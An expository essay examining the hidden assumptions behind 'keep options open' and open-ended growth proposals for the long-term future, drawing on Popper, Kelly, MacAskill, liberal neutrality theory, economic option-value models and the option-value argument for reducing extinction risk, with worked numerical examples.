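# Hidden assumptions behind keeping options open and open-ended growth

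## What is proposed, and which assumptions it rests on

Open-ended proposals for the long-term future recommend keeping options open, fixing problems as they arise, and continuing to increase wealth, knowledge and reach, without specifying an ideal society. Much of their appeal comes from option value, the extra worth of being able to choose after learning more instead of committing now. The proposals also sound neutral because they don't seem to depend on one contested view of what is good, so a Catholic and a libertarian could apparently both accept them without compromising their beliefs.

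Critics dispute that keeping options open and pursuing open-ended growth are neutral. A plan that specifies no final goal can still rest on many assumptions about who will choose later and what growth does in the meantime.

### Proposals without a destination

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who wrote against totalitarianism during the Second World War, greatly influenced the modern suspicion of ideal societies. In *Utopia and Violence*, he argued that no scientific method can settle a dispute between two ultimate goals. Planners who need one goal to stay fixed for decades must therefore persuade or crush everyone who prefers another. They must keep doing so because people's ideas change while the society is being built.

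Popper's alternative was piecemeal engineering, in which reformers change one institution at a time, watch what happens and correct their mistakes, much as engineers refine a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that the small scale matters because reformers who change many institutions at once cannot tell which change caused which effect. Popper told reformers to start with the most urgent evils, such as poverty, war and disease. He thought people could agree on these far more easily than on an ideal, since those who suffer from them can describe them to everyone else.

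Piecemeal engineering relies on a standard, even though it has no blueprint. Popper held that public policy should try to reduce misery, not promote happiness, and he denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another person's pain. Many people reject both claims.

Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word protopia for a related idea in 2011. In *Protopia*, a post on his blog The Technium, it means a state that is better today than yesterday, if only by a little. Kelly has since estimated the improvement at perhaps one or two per cent a year, compounding. Over three centuries, even one per cent a year multiplies whatever is growing by about 20, and two per cent by about 380. In his account, what grows is the range of things people can choose to do and be. He does not expect problems to become fewer. Ships brought shipwrecks, cheap food brought obesity,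 and he thinks AI will bring the greatest problems yet.

Kelly (2014), in *The Technium*, argues that more choice counts as improvement even though every tool can also do harm. A stone hammer can kill someone or help to build a shelter, so the power to harm and the power to help grow together and seem to cancel out. But before the hammer existed nobody could choose between those uses, and Kelly calls the extra choice "an unalloyed good", enough to tip the balance very slightly towards good. He concedes that technology sometimes eliminates older choices, but he thinks the net effect is still positive. Kelly therefore measures improvement by options added, whereas Popper measures it by miseries removed, and the same year could go well by one measure and badly by the other.

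The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that fixing problems one by one will not be enough when superintelligence arrives, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. Many huge problems would come at once, and people would need some way to rank them. They would have to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom and security. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate state of society that is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody can yet describe that future. He calls this state viatopia. He compares humanity to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but can still know that a good education will help. One candidate for viatopia is the long reflection, a proposed period of collective moral inquiry before irreversible steps.

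A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines viatopia more exactly. A society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. Suppose the best feasible outcome scores 100. A society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching 90 and a 40 per cent chance of ending at 0 has an expected score of 54, so it qualifies. If the chance of ending at 0 is instead 30 per cent, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a horrific outcome that scores −200, the expected score drops to 34 and the society no longer qualifies. The definition doesn't specify what makes an outcome score highly. It assumes that an observer could score whole histories against one another, and MacAskill offers variants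 for moral views on which this makes no sense.

What would put a society on track? MacAskill starts from the philosopher John Rawls's primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, and proposes societal primary goods, things that help a society whatever future its members are aiming at. He lists five:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
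- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other contests that leave the parties worse off overall
- the ability to reap gains from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

MacAskill also includes conditions that help a society to steer. These are preserving optionality, so that a wide variety of futures stays possible, along with reflection on values, deliberation in which better arguments win out, and decision procedures that help people to realise what they value. He also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the whole arrangement. This is in some tension with optionality, since later people could not easily choose a different arrangement, though MacAskill could reply that the stability protects many other options. He calls the list a provisional illustration of viatopia, not a definition, so rejecting one item does not refute the idea.

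Companies argue for open-ended growth more bluntly. The first guiding principle in Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) is "Growth is infinite." The plan adds that growth in one area does not require decline in another, and that better technology and new ideas can remedy resource shortages. Tesla calls its goal "sustainable abundance" and mostly lets individuals decide what the abundance is for. Its humanoid robot, for instance, is meant to give people more time to do what they love.

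SpaceX went further in February 2026, when it bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Telecompetitor's *SpaceX Acquires xAI as Musk Eyes Space Based Data Centers* quotes a memo on the purchase in which Musk described a million satellites working as orbital data centres as "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The term comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 ranked civilisations by the power they command. A type I civilisation commands roughly the power available on a planet, type II the whole output of a star, and type III the output of a galaxy.

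The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 20 trillion times what humanity uses now. Musk wrote of launching a million tons of satellites a year at 100 kilowatts a ton, or 100 gigawatts a year, and eventually of adding a terawatt a year. At a steady terawatt a year, reaching the Sun's full output (type II) would take about 380 trillion years. The memo makes sense only if the yearly additions keep growing, which Musk expects. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, quotes his hope for "self-growing bases on the Moon" and, in the end, "expansion to the Universe". Mogensen pointed out that week, in *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*, that the rocket for the job was behind schedule and had yet to prove reliable at putting satellites into orbit. The memo also gives a purpose, to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars", which is a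 value judgment that not everyone shares.

### Neutral in what sense?

Political philosophers have argued for decades over whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes several things "neutral" might mean, three of which also apply to plans for the future.

Neutrality of aim rules out policies intended to help or hinder a particular conception of the good. A state violates it by funding one church in order to win that church converts.

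Neutrality of justification requires that the basic reason for a policy not be a judgment that one conception of the good is worth more than another. Suppose the drafters of a constitution protect all speech equally because they think a life of free inquiry is the best life. Their reason is not neutral, even though they are not trying to advance any creed.

Neutrality of effect requires that a policy not leave some conceptions of the good more successful than others, measured from a suitable baseline. Patten imagines a council that opens a field to any team sport in a town full of softball players. The town's cricketers have the same permission to use the field as everyone else, but they are too few to form a team.

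The proposals above are strongest in their aims, because Popper, Kelly and MacAskill all refuse to pick an end state. Tesla mostly refuses too, but Musk's memo does pick one. The justifications are weaker. Popper's reason is that misery has a claim on public policy that happiness lacks, and Kelly's is that added choice is good in itself. Either could be right, but a person has to be persuaded of it before accepting the proposal that rests on it.

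Almost no policy is neutral in its effects, as Patten points out. Basic liberties make dull and unpopular ways of living harder to sustain, and liberals do not think they owe anyone compensation for that. Showing that a proposal has uneven effects is therefore not much of an objection by itself. But while the council can change its rules for the field next year, settling another star system may be an irreversible step, an action whose main effects nobody can undo without unacceptable sacrifice. The people who wanted that system left alone would then lose permanently.

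Patten still defends a version of neutrality, but he openly bases it on a value that is not itself neutral, a fair opportunity for people to pursue the lives they actually want. This seems the right model for proposals about the future as well. A proposal can rest on a contested value and still be good, provided its defenders state that value and argue for it.

### A charter and its premises

An invented example makes the assumptions easier to find. Suppose that governments sign a short charter for the period after AGI, artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. It has four clauses:

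- (A) Keep every option open for later generations.
- (B) Raise output as fast as safety allows.
- (C) Settle other star systems.
- (D) Each year, fix the worst remaining problems.

No author proposes exactly this combination of clauses. Clause A is a blunter version of MacAskill's call for optionality, B and C follow the two companies, and D is close to Popper's view. MacAskill's essay does not endorse B or C.

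The clauses already need some interpretation. "Every option" in clause A, for example, would include setting up a tyranny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that only valuable options matter, so closing off a worthless one need not be a loss. But signatories who accept this view must judge which options are worthless, and a neutral charter was supposed to let them avoid that judgment.

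Even on a generous reading, the charter rests on seven premises, and serious people deny each of them. The first three concern the later choosers, meaning the later generations, institutions or AI systems that hold an option when the time comes to use it.

1. Later choosers will know more. Popper denied that any law of history guarantees this. Trends last only as long as the conditions behind them, and a pandemic or a technology that suits dictators could end this one.
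2. They will judge better. Critics of progress grant that science accumulates and see no matching accumulation of wisdom.
3. They will be able and willing to act on their judgment. Anyone who expects competition to do the steering doubts this. MacAskill himself worries that, without a positive vision, market and geopolitical dynamics will settle the outcome.
4. Wealth and power serve every aim. Pope Francis rejected this in his attack on the technocratic paradigm, his term for letting efficiency, control and profit set the standard for every decision. Defenders of a stationary state, an economy whose population and physical capital stay level while knowledge and culture may still develop, doubt it for countries that already have enough.
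5. Growing and expanding do not themselves close options. Environmentalists answer that extinct species do not come back. Many of them favour degrowth, a planned, democratic reduction of material and energy use in rich economies that aims to preserve or raise wellbeing.
6. More beings and more scale are not bad in themselves. Defenders of suffering-focused ethics, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods, reply that more beings can mean more victims.
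7. People can measure improvement without agreeing on a goal. Sceptics say that "better" has no content until someone says better in what respect, and Popper and Kelly, with their different counts, are a case in point.

Clause A is worth little unless later choosers know more, judge better and can act on that judgment. Clause B assumes that wealth serves every aim and that growth leaves the other options intact. Clause C depends on all of that and on the premise about scale. Clause D requires a way to measure what is worst.

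None of the premises has to be certain, but they must all be true at once, which is less likely than one might expect. If each of the three premises about later choosers had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and the three were independent, the chance of all three being true would be about 51 per cent. They are probably not independent, since people who know more may well judge better, so the real figure would be somewhat higher, but still far too low to take all three for granted.

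### Every course has a default

Governments that find all this too contentious cannot avoid the choice by leaving the charter unsigned, because some default always applies. A default is the course people follow unless someone gives a good enough reason to leave it. If governments take no position on going to the stars, the default is that whichever company or state can launch first decides. If they forbid launches until further notice, the default is that nobody goes.

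The cautious default also rests on assumptions. People who want to keep the economy at its present size must assume that present wealth is enough for everyone, including those who are now poor, or would be if it were shared differently. People who want to keep humanity on one planet must assume that it will survive there long enough to use the options it is saving. Both limits require someone who can enforce them without becoming a danger too. A moratorium also depends on the three premises of clause A, because the usual reason for waiting is that later decision-makers will know more, judge better and be free to act.

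## Valuing an open option when the later chooser shares your aims

Clause A of the charter, which keeps every option open for later generations, looks best when the later chooser differs from today's decision-maker only in having better information. The case for it then follows from expected-value arithmetic and doesn't require a special preference for caution.

Suppose a government can take an irreversible step that will prove to be worth either +40 or −60, with equal chances. It can act now, forbid the step permanently, or wait. Waiting lowers the payoff by 5 but reveals the step's value, and a later chooser with the same aims then takes the step only if its value is +40.

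| Course | If the step is good | If the step is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | +40 | −60 | −10 |
| Forbid for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then choose | +35 | −5 | +15 |

Waiting is worth 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15, more than either alternative. The whole gain comes from being able to act differently depending on what is learned. A permanent ban and a rash launch both give up that ability, so the argument doesn't support permanent bans.

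A planner who considered only the average of the two outcomes, −10, would ban the step and miss the 15 that waiting is worth. If the good outcome were worth +80 instead, the average would be +10 and the same planner would act at once, although waiting would be worth 35.

### The two-period model

Two papers turned this into a general result. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) began by objecting that studies of pollution damage had treated uncertain outcomes as certain. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their expected values take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

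Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the argument in Hanemann's simpler notation. The owner of some wild land can develop it now (d₁ = 1) or preserve it for now (d₁ = 0). The first-period benefit, B₁(d₁), is known. The second-period benefit is B₂(0, θ) if the land is still wild and B₂(1, θ) if it is developed. θ stands for what is not yet known, such as the medical value of a plant. E[ ] means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities.

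Developing now settles both periods, so it is worth B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] whether or not anyone ever learns θ. The value of preserving depends on whether the owner will learn θ before the second period:

- without learning, V\*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}
- with learning, V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Option value is V̂(0) − V\*(0). It can't be negative, because picking the best use for each θ does at least as well on average as picking one use for all. In the +40/−60 example it is 20 − 0 = 20 before subtracting any loss from waiting, so waiting makes sense only if that loss is at most 20.

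Fisher and Hanemann also applied the model to a wild relative of maize that grows in the mountains of western Mexico and might yield a perennial crop. Using partly invented figures, they assumed a 25 per cent chance of any benefit from preserving the habitat, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 per cent chance of a benefit from developing it, up to $7 billion. Expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. Option value was still $0.328 billion, so development should start at once only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that. The large gap in future benefits doesn't affect this decision because the owner can still develop later.

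Irreversibility counts against a step but does not rule it out. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the original 1974 paper, in which irreversibility reduces the benefits of a step, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". The proof covers only all-or-nothing choices, or benefits that rise linearly with the amount developed. When people can choose how much to develop and benefits are not linear, the prospect of learning can sometimes justify developing more now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the true exceptions are rare and probably unimportant in practice.

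There is little evidence on the size of option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than pricing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world and their growing scarcity. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to spend another year learning whether the clean-up was worthwhile accounted for over three-quarters of what respondents said they would pay. I would put more weight on the forest study, because the survey had a small sample and asked a hypothetical question.

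### A different option value from finance

Investors have their own version of option value, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in a 1994 book. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and building the factory uses up the option. The investment and environmental concepts are not formally equivalent, as Traeger (2014) shows in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Fisher (1997) had argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that they were.

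The environmental economists compare waiting and learning with waiting without learning. Dixit and Pindyck compare the best plan when the planner can wait and learn with the best plan when the planner must choose now or never. In the +40/−60 example, both comparisons give a difference of 20 before the cost of waiting, because a planner who had to choose now or never would choose never.

The environmental and Dixit-Pindyck measures of option value differ when acting now is already attractive. In an example from *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0 with equal chances, so doing it now is worth 1 on average. Suppose delay reduces all costs and benefits to 90 per cent of their value. Waiting and learning is then worth 0.5 × 3 × 0.9 = 1.35, so it is better to wait than to act now. Waiting without learning is worth 0.9. Option value in the environmental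 sense is therefore 1.35 − 0.9 = 0.45, while the Dixit-Pindyck value is 1.35 − 1 = 0.35.

If delay reduces every payoff to 60 per cent of its value, waiting and learning is worth only 0.9, and the investor should act now. The Dixit-Pindyck value falls to zero, but the environmental economists' value is still 0.3. So an option can have value in the environmental economists' sense even when waiting is not worthwhile.

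Neither figure is a separate good to add to the total, as timber or clean water would be. The 15 in the table already includes the gain from learning, so adding 20 for option value would count that gain twice.

### Free information and larger menus

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved a more general result about learning. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and finds forerunners in the work of Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good's theorem concerns a single person who maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. If she can make a free observation before choosing, doing so never lowers her expected utility, and raises it unless the same act would be best whatever she saw.

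In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the proof with an analogy. If each American state has whichever tax regime produces the most income there, national income will be at least as high as under the best uniform regime. In the proof, observations correspond to the states and acts to the tax regimes.

The theorem applies only when looking is free, meaning that it takes no money or time and gives up no other opportunity, so it does not by itself justify a wait that costs 5. It also requires that looking not change the facts.

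Ahmed and Salow think that learning more before choosing can leave someone worse off even when the later chooser shares her aims. In one example, a clock has 60 unmarked positions, and a glance locates the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, and two of those three are even. Someone who looks will therefore always think the wrong answer, odd or even, is more likely. Suppose she can buy a bet on either answer for 60 cents, and it pays a dollar if she is right. She would sensibly refuse both bets before looking, but after looking she would always buy the losing one. The example depends on a disputed view of perception, on which people can't always tell exactly what their evidence is.

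*Can free evidence be bad?* raises a more serious problem for plans about the far future. Good's theorem doesn't extend to people whose beliefs are too imprecise for a single probability, under the plausible theories of how they should decide. Hardly anyone could honestly give a single probability that settling another star system will turn out well, for example.

The theorem also doesn't cover groups. Homeowners can insure one another against fire while nobody knows whose house will burn. If everyone finds out in advance, the owners of the safe houses have no reason to join. If the homeowners dislike risk, the free information leaves them all worse off in expectation.

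Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who always consider a menu at least as good as any smaller menu drawn from it. Such a diner may prefer a menu of fish and steak to either dish alone, though she will eat only one. Kreps showed that these preferences can be understood as those of someone unsure of her future tastes. She values a menu by adding up the value of its best dish under each taste she might have.

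The axiom is plausible only if the diner wants her future tastes to be satisfied. Someone giving up alcohol may want a hotel room without a minibar, and a government may want to limit the options of successors whose aims it fears.

### What the 15 depends on

Waiting was worthwhile in the example because the chooser learned the truth. Suppose the chooser instead gets a report that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the truth is good or bad. Acting on good news is then worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 20. Good news comes half the time, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 5. At 70 per cent accuracy, waiting only breaks even. At 60 per cent, the report is worthless because acting on good news gains nothing on average.

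People can learn some things only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper gives the example of drilling for oil off California, where exploratory wells show whether there is enough oil to sell. Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental questions are different, since biologists can study a plant without clearing its habitat. But when people can learn only by acting, a small trial may be better than either waiting or going ahead in full. Popper's piecemeal reformers are also supposed to learn through small trials.

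The option must also still be open after the wait. With a perfect report, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 25 per cent, since 0.25 × 20 equals the cost of 5. With the 80 per cent report, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. A war, a rival's launch or the loss of the necessary skills could close the option.

The last condition is that the later chooser shares your aims. If she would take the step after bad news, or refuse it after good news, the 15 disappears no matter how much she knows.

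### How the calculation goes wrong in practice

Options should be judged by their value, but people often just count them. Suppose a society can take only one of a hundred options, each worth 1 whatever happens. Under Kreps's rule only the best item counts, so the whole set is worth 1. The society would be much better off giving up all hundred to save the one option in the example, which is worth 15 even after subtracting what is lost by waiting. Neither the advice to "keep every option open" nor Kelly's habit of treating each added choice as a gain accounts for this.

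Advocates of delay also tend to leave out the losses it causes. If each year of waiting in the example reduced the value by 5 and the truth took five years to emerge, waiting would be worth 20 − 25 = −5, and forbidding the step for good would be better. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, adds that delay often shrinks the benefits gradually and sometimes misses an opportunity altogether. The people harmed by delay may also not be the ones who benefit, as when a patient dies while a government deliberates over a new treatment.

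The subtlest mistake is to treat only one of two irreversible choices as irreversible. This mistake is easy to make because any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs one way, as Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Each side in a dispute can therefore apply the word to the losses it fears most. In climate policy, the OECD chapter notes, money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that builds up while governments wait is irreversible too.

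Suppose, using invented numbers, that cutting emissions now costs 30 and prevents all damage. There is an even chance that warming is serious, in which case doing nothing would cost 100. An analyst who treats only the spending as irreversible will recommend waiting, since governments would then pay the 30 only if warming proved serious, an average cost of 15. But if serious warming would do 40 of irreversible damage during the wait, waiting costs 70 half the time, an average of 35, and acting now is cheaper. Governments deciding on clause C have the same problem, since going to the stars and staying at home can each close options permanently.

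## Valuing an open option when the later chooser has other aims

Waiting to decide on an irreversible step can be a bad bet if the later chooser has different aims, even if she knows everything about the step. In the earlier example, the step will prove to be worth either +40 or −60 with equal chances, and a permanent ban is worth 0. Waiting reveals which value is correct but subtracts 5 from the final value. In the table below, only the later chooser varies, and all figures measure outcomes by the aims of today's decision-maker.

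| Later chooser | If the step is good | If the step is bad | Average | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares your aims | +35 | −5 | +15 | n/a |
| Never acts | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0.25 |
| Acts whatever the news | +35 | −65 | −15 | 0.5 |
| Acts only when the news is bad for you | −5 | −65 | −35 | 0.7 |

The last column assumes that the later chooser will either share your aims, with probability p, or behave as that row describes. Waiting then beats a ban only if p is above the figure shown. Waiting is worth 15 if the chooser shares your aims. If the chooser would instead act whatever the news, it is worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 − 5 = −15, so its expected value is 15p − 15(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.5. If the chooser would instead act only when the news is bad for you, waiting is worth −35, and 15p − 35(1 − p) is positive only if p is above 0.7.

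In general, let S be the value of waiting for a chooser who shares your aims, O its value with the other chooser, and K the value of the best commitment you could make today. Leaving the option open is better if pS + (1 − p)O > K, or equivalently if

p > (K − O) / (S − O).

The break-even chance rises with the size of the possible loss. If the bad outcome were −600, a like-minded chooser would still make waiting worth 15, because she never takes the step after bad news. A chooser who always acts would make waiting worth 20 − 300 − 5 = −285, and the break-even chance would be 0.95. So it can be reasonable to trust a future government with a ring road but not with a decision about other star systems, even if the same people would make both decisions.

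Sometimes the risk is that the later chooser will refuse to act. If the good outcome were +80, acting now would be worth 10 on average. Waiting would be worth 35 if the later chooser were like-minded and −5 if they never acted. Waiting would therefore beat acting now only if p, the probability of a like-minded chooser, were above 0.375.

### Negative option value

The proof that option value can't be negative assumes that the owner learns the state of the world, θ, and then makes the choice, and so gets the average of max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}. If someone else decides, the owner gets the average of B₂(d(θ), θ), where d(θ) is that person's choice. This average can't be higher than the first, and it can be lower than what the owner would get from a fixed choice made in advance.

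In the example, option value before subtracting the cost of waiting is 20 if the later chooser is like-minded, −10 if they always act, and −30 if they act only on bad news.

Better information for the later chooser can even leave you worse off. Suppose her gains and losses mirror yours, so that she loses 40 when you gain 40 and gains 60 when you lose 60. If she learns nothing, she takes the step because it is worth +10 to her on average, which makes waiting worth −15 to you. If she learns the truth, she takes the step only when it hurts you, and waiting is worth −35 to you, which is 20 less. So the charter's first premise, that later choosers will know more, supports keeping options open only when their aims are close enough to yours.

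### Binding a successor

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. Parfit thought she might reasonably believe that the middle-aged man could not release her from a promise she had made to the young one.

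The nobleman fears that the later chooser, his older self, will never act, so he acts now. But the document binds his older self whether he has lost his ideals or learned something, so the nobleman also gives up the chance to act on what he might learn. If the older man discovered that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year, the young man would presumably want him to reconsider.

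The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied a milder conflict in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). Kreps's diner, who was unsure of her future tastes, never preferred a smaller menu. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner sometimes does, because a tempting dish can cost her something even if she doesn't order it. They give each dish x a considered value u(x) and a temptation value v(x), and value a menu at

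max[u(x) + v(x)] − max[v(x)],

where each maximum is taken over the dishes on that menu. Suppose salad has u = 10 and v = 0, while a burger has u = 4 and v = 3. A menu with only salad is worth 10. With both dishes on the menu she still orders salad, but resisting the burger costs her 3, so the menu is worth 7. If the burger's temptation value were 8, she would give in, and the menu would be worth only 4. A society that keeps a dangerous capability without using it may pay a similar cost, since it needs guards and inspectors for as long as anyone might be tempted.

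Governments face the nobleman's problem whenever they expect to lose an election. They usually can't forbid a successor to spend, but they can leave it less money. In *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, Persson and Svensson (1989) considered a conservative government that wants low public spending and knows a bigger-spending one will replace it. If it cuts taxes and borrows, its successor will have to service the debt and will spend less. Spending ends up between the levels the two governments would have chosen if each had stayed in power throughout.

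The drawback is that taxes are too low now and too high later, which distorts the economy more than steady taxes would. A conservative government borrows for this purpose only if it is stubborn, meaning it cares more about reaching its preferred level of spending than about avoiding that distortion. A left-wing government that expects to lose has the opposite incentive, to raise taxes and pay off debt so that its successor has the money to spend more.

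Alesina and Tabellini (1990), in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt*, assumed instead that governments disagree about what to spend money on. A government that values defence and cares little about welfare expects its successor to have the opposite priorities. It can borrow now to spend on defence, and the repayments will come mostly out of its successor's welfare spending. A government with the opposite priorities has the same incentive, so both borrow too much.

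Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, compared the two theories using 277 Swedish municipalities, which held seven elections between 1974 and 1994. Right-wing governments that were certain to lose power ran up 15 per cent more debt than those certain to keep it. Left-wing governments in the same position cut debt by 11 per cent. Persson and Svensson predicted this pattern, whereas Alesina and Tabellini expected both sides to borrow more.

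Nobody can observe how likely a government thought it was to lose power, so Pettersson Lidbom estimated this partly from how often power had changed hands in each municipality. The estimate could mislead if politically unstable places differ in other lasting ways that affect borrowing, though he found no sign of this in his statistical tests. Four earlier studies found no systematic evidence of strategic debt, but they used American or international data, which covered either few elections or very different political systems. I find the Swedish evidence more convincing because all the municipalities voted on the same dates under the same rules.

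Binding successors can make sense for each government and still be bad for everyone. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, debt is higher than a planner acting for society as a whole would choose, and it grows as the parties disagree more. Generations that each restrict the next to protect their own aims could all end up worse off in much the same way.

### Serving aims you don't share

Today's decision-maker could instead count the satisfaction of later people as a success, whatever their tastes turn out to be. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, modelled a planner with this attitude. She controls a fixed stock of something like oil, and whatever she uses is gone for good. At some unknown date people's tastes will change. With probability q they will get (1 + α) times as much benefit from any given rate of use, and otherwise they will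 get (1 − β) times as much. The expected multiplier is

Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β).

If Γ = 1, the planner should use the oil exactly as she would if tastes would never change. For example, suppose later people are equally likely to value oil 50 per cent more or 50 per cent less. Γ is then 1, so the possibility that they will value it more is no reason to save extra. If the chance of the increase is 60 per cent, Γ is 1.1 and she should save more, and if it is 40 per cent, Γ is 0.9 and she should save less.

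The adjustment can be small. Suppose she knows when tastes will change, and would leave half the oil for people after that date if tastes were not going to change. Suppose also that each one per cent rise in use adds the same amount of benefit. A Γ of 1.1 then raises the later people's share from half to only about 52 per cent.

A forest is more complicated because people value having it as well as using it. Even if tastes never changed, the planner would keep some of it forever. Beltratti and colleagues showed that uncertainty about how much later people will value the standing forest can raise or lower the amount she keeps. If the chance that they will value it more is small, she keeps less.

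Beltratti and colleagues conclude that there is an extra reason to conserve a resource like oil only if later people will value it more on average. Defenders of clause A often argue that later generations might care more than we do about whatever we are about to destroy, but for such a resource that possibility isn't enough. This is consistent with the earlier result that option value can't be negative, because the owner in that model could change the use of the land after learning something. Here the uncertainty is about how much a given use will be worth to someone else.

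Deferring to later tastes seems right for oil and probably for forests, but few people would defer on every aim. The fact that later people might enjoy cruelty is no reason to leave them the means to practise it. A planner therefore has to decide which differences in aims to respect and which to guard against, and that decision is not neutral.

### The option of not settling space

One debate about human extinction centers on whether later people will have the right aims. Some people doubt that humanity's future will be good on balance, because settling other star systems could spread suffering as well as happiness. A common reply is that humanity should survive anyway and decide later whether to settle them, because extinction is irreversible, while survivors who conclude that settlement would be bad can stay home.

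In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, gave this reply its most careful assessment. For them, deferring makes sense only if later agents would decide better than we would. Later agents could improve on us in three respects:

- their values
- their knowledge of what settlement would be like, and their ability to reason about it
- their willingness and ability to act on moral conclusions, which requires both unselfishness and coordination

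To refrain from settling space, later agents would have to pass a threshold in all of these at once. A civilisation with excellent values and good forecasts might still expand because expansion is profitable, or because it can't stop a single group from launching. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the threshold may be quite high, and that progress that falls short of it adds no option value.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge whether later agents have "better values" by the preferences we would have after ideal reflection, not by our present opinions, so someone who disagrees with us today could still count as like-minded. Aims that overlap only partly may also be good enough. If we cared only about X, and later agents cared equally about X, Y and Z, they might still produce more X than we could because they would know so much more.

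They illustrate the problem with invented numbers. The actors who control the future are equally likely to be good, meaning that they have exactly the aims we would have after reflection, or indifferent to those aims. Reflection is also equally likely to lead us to a view on which preventing bad things matters far more than creating good ones, or to a balanced view that also values creating good things. The table gives the value of settling space in each case.

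| View we would reach after reflection | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on preventing bad things | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | +100 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. If the later actors have the option of staying at home, good actors who hold the view focused on preventing bad things will use it, so the −10 becomes 0. Indifferent actors will settle anyway, so the −100 doesn't change. The average rises only to −1.25, a gain of 2.5. If someone could prevent settlement in all three bad cases, the average would be 25.

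With these numbers, the option also only slightly reduces how much one has to trust later actors. Settlement is worthwhile on average if the chance of good actors is above about 54 per cent without the option, or about 51 per cent with it.

In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's quantitative model, option value came to 0.07, in arbitrary units, when the value of the future had a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9. If the possible futures followed a bell curve centred on zero with the same interval, the ability to decline every bad one would be worth about 0.22. By that measure, the option of staying at home is worth about a third of its ideal value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this value "fairly moderate" and stress that it depends heavily on a person's moral and empirical views.

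The value of leaving a decision to later agents depends heavily on what a person is uncertain about. Someone who trusts those agents but doesn't know which moral view is right should put a high value on letting them decide, while someone whose main worry is that they won't be altruistic gains nothing from deferring to them.

### Failing where it is most needed

In the two-by-two table, the option of staying at home avoids the loss of 10 but not the loss of 100. Oswald-Drummond generalised the point in a forum post, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, arguing that people in a terrible future are unlikely to have the motivation or ability to stop and reflect together, let alone to shut their civilisation down. If they had both, it is hard to see how their future would have become so terrible.

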